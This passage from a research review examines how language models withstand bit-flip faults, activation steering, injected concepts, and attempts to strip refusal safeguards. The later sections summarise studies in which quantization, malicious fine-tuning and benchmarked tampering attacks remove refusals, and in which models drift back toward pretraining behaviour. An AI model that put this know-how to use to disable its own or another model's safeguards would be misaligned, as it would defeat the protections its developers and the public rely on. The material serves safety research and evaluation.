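Liu and Chen ran four larger models at the same error rate, with 1,000 seeds each, and again counted a run as failed if perplexity rose above 100. The last column of the table shows the total number of flips divided by the number of failures.

| Model | Flips per run | Failed runs | Worst perplexity | Flips per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 | 430 million |
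| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 | 460 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 | 2.3 billion |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 | 15.5 billion |

At this rate, Qwen2.5-7B failed 17 times as often as the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but it received 18 times as many flips, so the risk per flip was almost the same. The two models are therefore about equally robust to a given number of flips, which agrees with what Sun and colleagues found in the same family, but the larger one is much more fragile at a given error rate. The formula above gives about 7 bits that could each ruin the smaller model and about 115 that could each ruin the larger, so the number of critical bits seems to have grown roughly in proportion to size.

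The pattern may differ in the Llama models. Each failed once, so at an equal flip rate the larger one did no worse, and it had fewer failures per flip. However, the two models belong to different generations, and one failure each is too few for a firm comparison. The difference between 2 and 34 failures in Qwen2.5 is too large to be chance. Using a perplexity of 100 as the limit for every model also favours the larger ones, because their perplexity starts lower and has further to rise.

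At much higher error rates, average damage does fall with model size. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that corrects errors in the four highest bits of selected 8-bit weights, about 40% of the total. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models they tested, with and without this protection.

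| Model | No errors | Unprotected, 1% of bits flipped | Protected, 6% flipped | Protected, 8% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 42.9 | 1,000,000 (upper limit) | 61.1 | 1,909 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.7 | 950,000 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.4 | 220,000 | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.72 | 3,900 | 7.72 | 7.74 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.19 | 380 | 6.20 | 6.20 |

Without protection, a 1% error rate makes all of these models useless, even though the larger ones have much lower perplexity. With protection, most of the remaining errors are in the low-order bits and change each weight only slightly, much like the weight noise that larger models also tend to tolerate better.

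Part of the size effect may come from the rounding method. Rahaman and colleagues used one rounding step size for each weight matrix in models below 7 billion parameters, but a separate step size for each output of a matrix in the larger ones. A shared step size is usually coarser, so every flip moves a weight further. The perplexity tests also kept errors out of the layers that held the check bits.

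The ranking reversed when measured by accuracy. At a 6% error rate, the protected Qwen2-1.5B's score on the MMLU exam fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues say the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lost more because some of their check bits were in layers exposed to errors during the accuracy tests. Neither score therefore isolates the effect of model size.

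### Designing fault tests for larger models

A size comparison should use the same error rate, number format and rounding method for every model. Reporting the number of flips as well lets readers calculate the risk per flip. To predict failures on real hardware, engineers can multiply that risk by the number of stored bits, the hardware's error rate per hour and the hours of use.

Detecting rare collapses requires many seeds. If a model has no failures in n random runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Researchers therefore need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. Rahaman and colleagues averaged results over three seeds. At a failure rate of 3.4%, which Qwen2.5-7B had in the previous test, three runs would show no failures about 90% of the time.

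Thousands of runs take a lot of compute for a large model, but testers can use them more efficiently by concentrating on the most damaging bits. With single flips in bfloat16, for example, they could flip the highest exponent bit in half the runs and a random one of the other 15 bits in the rest. They would then multiply the first group's failure rate by 1/16 and the second's by 15/16, and add the results to estimate the failure rate for random flips.

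The results should include the share of runs that fail and the worst score, as well as the mean. Defining failure relative to each model's undamaged score, such as a tripling of perplexity, is fairer than using one limit for all sizes. Crashes need a separate count, because an operator can see a crash and restart the model, while a silent error reaches the user.

Finally, testers should let models write long answers with the damaged weight in place throughout. Multiple-choice tests end after one token and miss most of the harm a persistent fault can do. For computation faults, testers also have to match the timing of the fault to the length of the answer. Huang and colleagues note that they allowed up to 512 tokens on HumanEval, so some of their faults may have come after the useful part of a short answer was complete.

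## Steering a model off topic and watching it recover

Steering usually adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token a model generates. In one 2026 experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model sometimes stopped partway through an off-topic answer and started again, which four smaller models almost never did. It is unclear whether size explains the difference, and other studies disagree about whether larger models are harder to steer.

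### Boosting an unrelated feature

Steering a model towards a subject requires a direction in its activations that represents that subject. One source of such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognizable subject, such as cooking terms. Researchers boost a feature by adding its direction to the residual stream.

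In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 everyday prompts, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and boosted one unrelated feature on every token of the answer. A separate language model split each answer into attempts wherever the answering model explicitly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Without steering, answers averaged about 90. For each feature, the researchers set the steering strength so that first attempts would average 30. Much weaker steering had hardly any effect, and much stronger steering produced repetition or nonsense.

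In one run, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was boosted. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and did better than its first attempt in 3.8%, or about 185 responses. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, started again in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in less than 1%. Llama-3.3-70B also ranked first with four other judge models. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6% in a smaller sample.

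### What sets off a restart and what follows it

None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart, so steering must cause them, but perhaps only indirectly, by producing off-topic text that the model then reads. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers, placed them at the start of the model's answer and let it continue without steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, the same prompts led to restarts in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those helped. (The 2 to 3% rate is below 7.4% because the test left out prompts on which the model had corrected itself early.) Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering seems to hinder recovery.

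After a restart, the model's most recent text is on topic, which might be enough to keep the rest on topic too. The researchers checked this with 447 recoveries, using a judge that scored only relevance:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| With nothing before it | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| What the model actually wrote after its own restart | 54.5 |

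The on-topic passage accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained. McKenzie and colleagues treat the remaining 24 points as the main thing to explain, but some of them may come from a selection effect. A response counts as a recovery only if the later attempt improved, so the last row contains only successes, while the researchers did not filter the second row this way.

They also compared the model's activity on answers paired with the right prompt and with the wrong one, and found 26 features that might produce the restarts. Switching off these features lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity gave 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of no change. On 20 new prompts, switching off the 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only three responses (12 against 9).

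Only about half of the 26 features were clearly more active on off-topic text, and the others also seemed to contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a circuit that monitors whether an answer is on topic.

### The largest model differed in more than size

McKenzie and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Increasing Gemma-2 from 2 to 27 billion parameters did not produce substantial recovery, and the two Llama models come from different releases. The researchers also steered Llama-3.3-70B at 41% of its depth, because the results were better there, and the other models at 48 to 62%, so the largest model had more layers left in which to respond.

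Part of the gap may come from how readily models write phrases such as "wait". When models were prompted to stop and get back on track if they noticed themselves drifting, Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Smaller models gained less. Training Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the same share of restarts helped. Responses that return to the subject without saying so also count as failures to recover. The researchers tried a judge meant to catch these cases, but it gave much higher scores than a human rater did.

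The calibration also limits the comparison because the researchers set the steering strength by its effect on first attempts, so a model that needed very strong steering would look the same as one that needed little. The experiment measures recovery from similar amounts of damage. Measuring how much steering each model can withstand would require a different test.

### The same push in models of different sizes

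*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* covers chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between refusing and complying with dangerous requests, added the resulting vector at one layer, and measured the change in the probability of the refusing answer. For the peak effect y in a model with x billion parameters, they fitted

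y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x).

This gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three free constants can pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off, so the fit is not evidence for an exponential law.

The researchers suspect that the additional computation in larger models outweighs the vector's effect. But the decline might also come from how the effect was scored. A push worth 2 logits raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 95% only to 99%. If the larger models started with more extreme probabilities, the same push would have seemed weaker. The same push in the other direction would lower 95% to 72%, which fits the finding that steering towards compliance worked better than steering towards refusal at every size.

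Another possibility is that the vector was shorter relative to the larger models' activations, and so a weaker push. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that activations also grow from layer to layer, so a fixed strength is a weaker push in later layers. The Llama 2 study does not report its vectors' lengths relative to the activations, so this explanation remains possible.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the lengths of steering vectors and activations in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Before any scaling, the steering vectors were 0.12 to 0.27 times as long as the activations, with no clear trend by model size. These differences in relative length therefore distort comparisons between models, but in this family they do not consistently make larger models look harder to steer.

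Steering seemed to get stronger with model size in tests that used unscaled vectors, a fixed layer and a score based on a single token. Wu and colleagues then scaled each vector to the activations, chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, and used a score that compared the target concept with a control. With these changes, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), which is not statistically significant.

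Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it accounts for differences between concepts but not between models. The effect fell from 17.2 at 1.7 billion parameters to 6.9 at 4 billion, then rose to 13.2 at 8 billion. Steering still worked in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

Pythia models showed the opposite trend to Llama 2. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that, between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the average change in probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037 and the number of steerable concepts from 5 to 9 out of 23. These studies do not support a general rule that larger models resist steering better.

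Relative length is less of a problem for the results on restarts, because McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength until the answers went wrong. If a vector was short for its model, they would have scaled it up more.

### Detecting noise and injected concepts

Models might resist a disturbance better if they could detect it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the research organization LawZero tested whether models can detect disturbances in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). They showed a model two sentences, disturbed its activations in every layer during one of them, and asked which sentence it was. The disturbance was either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets random activations to zero.

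All four models could locate the disturbance with around 80% accuracy or more, and the two Qwen3 models reached 100%. The researchers also asked other questions, such as which sentence was about animals, to check that models weren't just naming the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. The table shows the level at which each disturbance first affected the answers about its location, then the level at which accuracy on the simple control questions fell below 95%.

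| Model | Dropout rate | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.011 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.10 to 0.84 | 0.01 to 0.66 |

Within Qwen3, a stronger disturbance was needed to make the larger model respond, and also to make it fail simple questions. This looks more like higher tolerance than better detection. The dropout results are easier to compare because a dropout rate is a share of the activations, whatever their size. The same σ may be a larger disturbance in one model than in another. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Fornasiere and colleagues do not report results for the five other models they tried, most of which were smaller.

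Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed any sign of telling noise from dropout, and it answered "noise" just 15.5% of the time even at the highest noise level.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found a clearer size trend when they injected concept vectors into one of five sentences. At the best layer and strength for each model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model located the injection about 88% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter model about 65%, while the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

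In a version with ten sentences, average accuracy over all layers and strengths was only 16.8%, 14.4% and 9.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on such examples raised the smallest model's average to 60.6% and the largest's to 28.3%, so small size doesn't prevent a model from learning the task.

Locating a disturbance may not take much self-monitoring either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from a 32-billion-parameter model's activations at the point where it answers. Even when the model had random, untrained weights, the classifier picked the right one of nine sentences 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so the architecture alone carries a trace of the disturbance forward to later tokens.

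Reporting whether any disturbance occurred at all is harder for a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected concepts into Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. A response counted only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. No released model gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Random vectors had to be longer to have any effect, and the model still detected only 9 of 100.

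Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, but capability and success were not strongly related among the rest. Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, so these results can't show a size trend. Post-training also affects performance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the pretrained version of Gemma-3-27B claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one, while the instruction-tuned version gave no false alarms.

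Yes-or-no questions are also unreliable in small models. Hahami and colleagues found that an injection in Llama-3.1-8B made "yes" more likely by the same amount even when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

Models that detect steering do not necessarily resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to detect injected concepts. The models detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts, but they also became 4 to 25 percentage points easier to steer on a test of factual questions.

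### Passive tolerance and active recovery

A model can withstand steering in two ways. In passive tolerance, the disturbance fades within a single pass through the network, as it does inside an activation plateau. In active recovery, the disturbance gets through and the model writes something wrong, then reads its own text and corrects it. Passive tolerance is visible in the next-token probabilities. Active recovery takes longer and doesn't require the model to detect anything inside itself.

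The Llama 2 study measured passive tolerance, because it scored a single answer choice. The restarts in Llama-3.3-70B are active recovery, since off-topic text alone could trigger them. After a restart, a mixture of the two could keep the answer on topic. No study covered here measures both across several sizes of one model family, so it is unknown whether they increase together as models get larger.

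Passive tolerance can mislead researchers who steer a model to find out what a direction represents, because a meaningful direction may seem to do nothing if the steering is too weak. They should try several strengths and report each one relative to the usual length of the activations, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) does. Active recovery makes steering look weaker than it was when a long answer gets a single score, because that score combines the off-topic beginning with the corrected ending. Scoring the first attempt separately avoids this.

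Developers who use steering as a safeguard can overcome passive tolerance by steering more strongly, but this may damage other abilities. Raj steered seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and chose the settings that had the strongest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a set limit. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Some of the settings also harmed abilities that the three benchmarks don't cover.

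Prompting may often be a better choice than activation steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares 23 methods on two models and finds that steering balances effect and side effects no better than prompting does.

Active recovery could protect a model against an attacker who steers it, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that it could also undo steering meant to keep a model safe. It occurred in only 3.8% of responses, or 14.8% with the special prompt, which is too rare to serve as a defence. They also tested only steering towards unrelated subjects, leaving out more abstract features because models struggle to recognize steering with those features as abnormal. Steering towards dishonesty, for example, might produce text in which the model detects nothing to correct, whereas a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability is easy to spot.

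## Retraining a model to remove its safeguards

Unlike steering, which lasts only while someone applies it, retraining changes a model's weights permanently. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so its developers need to know its tamper resistance, meaning how hard it is to remove a safeguard by changing the weights. The usual safeguard is refusal, which developers add after pretraining by training the model to decline harmful requests.

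The results on noise and rounding suggest a hopeful argument. Larger models shrug off internal damage, so their safeguards should be harder to remove. This combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Safeguards in larger models survive accidental damage, such as rounding or pruning.
- They survive deliberate retraining.
- A retrained model drifts back to its earlier behaviour.

Some evidence supports the claim about accidental damage, but deliberate retraining has removed safeguards at every model size tested. Any drift probably weakens most safeguards.

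### Refusals after rounding and pruning

In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compression. The table shows how many refusals each model lost.

| Model | 8-bit rounding | 4-bit rounding | 10% of weights deleted | 20% of weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
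| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that size acts as a buffer, and the two Llama models fit that conclusion. But Gemma-2-2B did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Mistral-7B did much worse than either. Many of the changes were also toward refusal. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-1B switched between refusing and complying on 21 prompts, and on 16 of them it went from complying to refusing.

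These counts are rough because Li and colleagues treated any answer containing a word such as "sorry" or "illegal" as a refusal. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, checked a similar keyword detector against human labels. The detector found only a third of the refusals in a sample that deliberately included its known failures, and 60% when they left those out. It missed some refusals because one model family typed apostrophes with a different character.

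Guided by human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimate that 4-bit rounding raised harmful compliance by an average of 2.6 percentage points in eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Larger models were not generally less affected. In the SmolLM2 family, the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse rose by 4.0 points at 135 million parameters, 9.8 at 360 million and 18.5 at 1.7 billion. The rise may have been smaller in the smallest models simply because they refused fewer harmful prompts before rounding.

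*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses, which did shrink as model size increased. After 4-bit rounding with GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B, 21 in Llama-3.2-3B and 12 in Mistral-7B. With AWQ, a similar method, the rate fell by 62, 23 and 16 points. Text quality scores barely fell in any of these cases and rose in the smallest model, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the drop in refusals.

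Still, the rounding method mattered more than size. With Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format common on personal computers, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points. Abbas and colleagues used another 4-bit format on Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate had fallen 68 points under GPTQ. On prompts from the same public collection, the rate changed by only 0.4 points.

For models above 8 billion parameters, the evidence comes from rounding the activations that a model stores for earlier tokens. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded these activations in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen but only at 2 bits in Gemma, so model family again made a large difference.

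*QuantiBias* (2026) offers a reason why refusals of blatantly harmful requests often survive rounding. Suppose a model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by a margin m, and rounding shifts that margin by a random amount with spread σ. The chance that the answer flips is then

Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is four times σ, about 3 answers in 100,000 flip. Removing one bit doubles the rounding error, and the chance rises to 2.3%. Removing another raises it to 16%. Larger models would be safer on this account if they had wider margins or smaller shifts.

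### Actual rounding error against random error

The formula treats the shift as random, but a given rounding error always pushes a model in the same direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether that direction matters. The study covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, two of which changed significantly after 4-bit rounding.

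Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue harmful answers whose opening words Kaya had supplied. Llama-3.2-3B became less likely to comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Kaya then replaced the rounding error with shuffled or Gaussian errors of the same size, and also reversed the rounding error's sign. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points.

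| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random error of the same size, average of six draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Neither result in the last row is statistically significant alone. But when Kaya scaled the error from −1 to 2 times its real size, behaviour changed almost linearly. At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B already complied 5.8 points less often, although its prediction loss had risen by only 0.005 nats, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect.

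These rounding errors affected refusals more than random errors of the same size did on average, even though nobody chose the rounding errors for this effect. Someone who follows a gradient can choose a far more effective direction.

### Deliberate tampering in TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of deliberate tampering. It applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the attacks retrain the model on harmful examples in various forms. Two retrain it on harmless data to imitate accidental damage, and one shifts the model's activations without changing its weights.

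Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. They then kept the most harmful result in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without this limit, an attack can seem to succeed by badly damaging the model. When the search ran without it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

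Each model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, the worst-case scores were all between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Only one of these five had a clearly lower worst-case score, by 0.12, and its exam score before any attack was about 0.18 instead of 0.45.

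Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against weak attacks; after tuning, one defence reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker could train only briefly on mostly harmless data. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every tested model scored 0.82 or higher, even with the tuned defences.

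Two larger models received a shorter search with one or two attacks:

| Attack | 8 billion parameters | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on harmful examples, Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Retraining on harmful examples, Llama-3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Retraining combined with a jailbreak, Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

This is good evidence that size alone does not protect a model, at least up to 70 billion parameters. It doesn't show that larger models are easier to tamper with, because the score also depends on competence, and a more capable model can give more specific and convincing harmful answers. The benchmark measures how harmful a model can become but not how much retraining that takes, so larger models might still need more.

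### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and teaches it not to use that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, after filtering out documents on biology that could be misused. The strict filter discarded every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8 to 9% of the data. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents for the last stage of training. Scores on unrelated tests did not fall noticeably.

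The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They also resisted retraining on harmless Wikipedia text, which rapidly undid circuit breaking, a defence that is added after pretraining and scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

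The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and no defence withstood retraining combined with such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which a model can show without knowing particular facts.

All of the study's models were the same size, so it can't show whether filtering protects larger models better or worse. An earlier study it cites reached similar conclusions in models of up to 500 million parameters, but with much shorter attacks. Larger models generally learn more from the same text, so they might also relearn the missing facts faster.

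### Elasticity

There is some evidence that a retrained model drifts back, but it matters which behaviour it drifts back to. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a property they call elasticity, which means that under further training a model loses behaviour learned from a little data faster than behaviour learned from a lot of data.

Their theorem treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small safety dataset D₂, and then receives a little additional data of another kind. Its compression gets worse on both datasets, but at different rates:

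rate of loss on D₂ ≈ k · rate of loss on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

This is true up to a constant factor. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 200 million of safety training, k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so a spring that is 10,000 times softer stretches 10,000 times as far.

A real model probably won't follow this ratio closely. The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues call its main limitation. It also assumes the model learned from all the datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and the most recent data can have a disproportionate influence.

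In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse. They interpret this as a pull towards the pretrained model, although the loss might be lower because earlier checkpoints write more predictable text.

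In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples lost their safe behaviour faster, and the decline then levelled off. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

This rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. The rebound also grew with the amount of pretraining data across TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

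Faster learning could explain the effect of size equally well. If a larger model learns more from each example, a few hundred unsafe conversations will change it more, whether or not they return it to an earlier state. Retraining towards behaviour that is rare in pretraining data would help distinguish the two explanations. The spring law also fits poorly with the results on overtraining. It implies that more pretraining makes a model's pretraining predictions harder to disturb, but Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged those predictions more after longer pretraining.

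### What a retrained model returns to

A model's weights stay fixed once training stops, so elasticity has no effect if an attacker removes a safeguard and stops there. It matters only if someone trains the model further, in which case the model tends to move towards whatever it learned from the most data.

For an ordinary refusal safeguard, this pull back toward pretraining behavior helps the attacker. Developers add refusals with a small amount of data, on top of pretraining text in which people answer all kinds of questions. If the pull strengthens with model size and pretraining data, larger models would lose added safeguards faster, contrary to the hopeful argument.

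A safeguard rooted in pretraining is like the stiff spring. The filtering results are consistent with this, since harmless retraining undid circuit breaking but not filtering. They don't confirm it, though, because the filtered models could not have learned the dangerous facts from Wikipedia text that lacks them.

Training after pretraining can also leave some lasting protection. In TamperBench, Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the version with pretraining only, and Qwen3 models of other sizes showed a similar gap. In Llama-3, the instruction-tuned models scored higher than the pretrained ones, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests, not because they refused less often.

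### Why tolerance of noise is not tamper resistance

A model can tolerate large random changes to its weights and still lose a safeguard to a small directed change. Suppose that moving the weights a distance of 1 in the right direction removes refusals from a model with 1 billion parameters and from one with 100 billion. In a model with n parameters, only about 1/√n of a random shift lies along any given direction, so random noise would need a length of about 32,000 to have the same typical effect in the smaller model and 316,000 in the larger. The larger model therefore tolerates ten times as much random noise, but an attacker has to move the weights the same distance in both.

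Real models show a similar contrast. Chen and colleagues found that over 90% of random directions left refusals in Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. In TamperBench, however, every undefended model of about that size had a worst-case score of at least 0.86.

Tolerance of noise may even help an attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals without ruining its other abilities. If a model still works well after its weights change, retraining should have fewer side effects. Gan and Isola also found a higher density of good solutions around larger models, and some of those solutions may perform well without refusing. This is a conjecture, since they measured scores on ordinary tasks and did not test refusals.

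Larger models do not always withstand damage well, either. When Gupta and colleagues removed about the same contribution from models of different sizes, the larger ones repaired less of the loss.

### The best case for larger models

Most people who round a model's weights only want to save memory, but they can damage its safeguards by accident. Protection against such damage is useful even if it does not stop an attacker. Within the Llama family, the larger models usually kept more of their refusals. Kaya also cites a 2026 study by Park, Kim and Lee in which safety failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

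Larger models may also have more room for backup safeguards. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) builds on the finding that removing a few neurons, or a single direction in the activations, can substantially weaken refusals. During fine-tuning, its method gradually removes the neurons that matter most for safety and trains the model to refuse using its other parts. In four models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%. But the main result concerns attacks that prune neurons. Backups may offer less protection against retraining, which can change every part of a network at once.

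Researchers have measured how harmful retraining can make a model, but not how the amount of retraining needed changes with model size. A direct test would use several sizes of one model family with the same pretraining data and safety training. It would measure the least retraining that lowers refusals to a set level with a fixed loss in other abilities. If that amount rose with size, larger models would have an advantage that TamperBench could not detect.

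O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even then, good training data would be a greater obstacle for an attacker than a few thousand extra training steps. They note that the biology dataset used in their attacks, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to create.

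## Sparsity, redundancy or superposition: which explains the results

Larger models usually lose less performance than smaller ones from weight noise, rounding and pruning. But retraining has removed safeguards at every size tested, and a random bit flip was about as dangerous in a large Qwen2.5 model as in a small one. A good explanation has to account for both the benefit of size and these exceptions. The usual candidates are sparsity, redundancy and superposition. A simpler one is that larger models have wider output margins, meaning a larger gap between the scores of the top answer and the next, so it takes a larger disturbance to change the answer.

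### Sparsity and idle neurons

If most neurons are inactive on a given input, most random damage falls on neurons the model isn't using. This can explain the effect of size only if a larger share of neurons is inactive in larger models.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured this share in three model families in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. Modern models produce many small activations but few exact zeros, so they kept the largest activations in each feed-forward block, up to a set share of the total, and zeroed the rest. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which it keeps 99% of its accuracy. The table gives averages over nine tests.

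| Family | Critical sparsity (parameters in billions) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 50% (1), 59% (4), 69% (12), 74% (27) |
| Llama-3 | 44% (1), 50% (3), 52% (8) |
| Qwen2.5 | 47% (0.5), 50% (1.5), 71% (3), 61% (7), 72% (14), 66% (32) |

Critical sparsity rises steadily with size in Gemma-3 and Llama-3 but unevenly in Qwen2.5, perhaps because width and depth do not grow evenly in that family. Because critical sparsity measures how much damage a model tolerates, its rise with size partly restates the pattern we want to explain.

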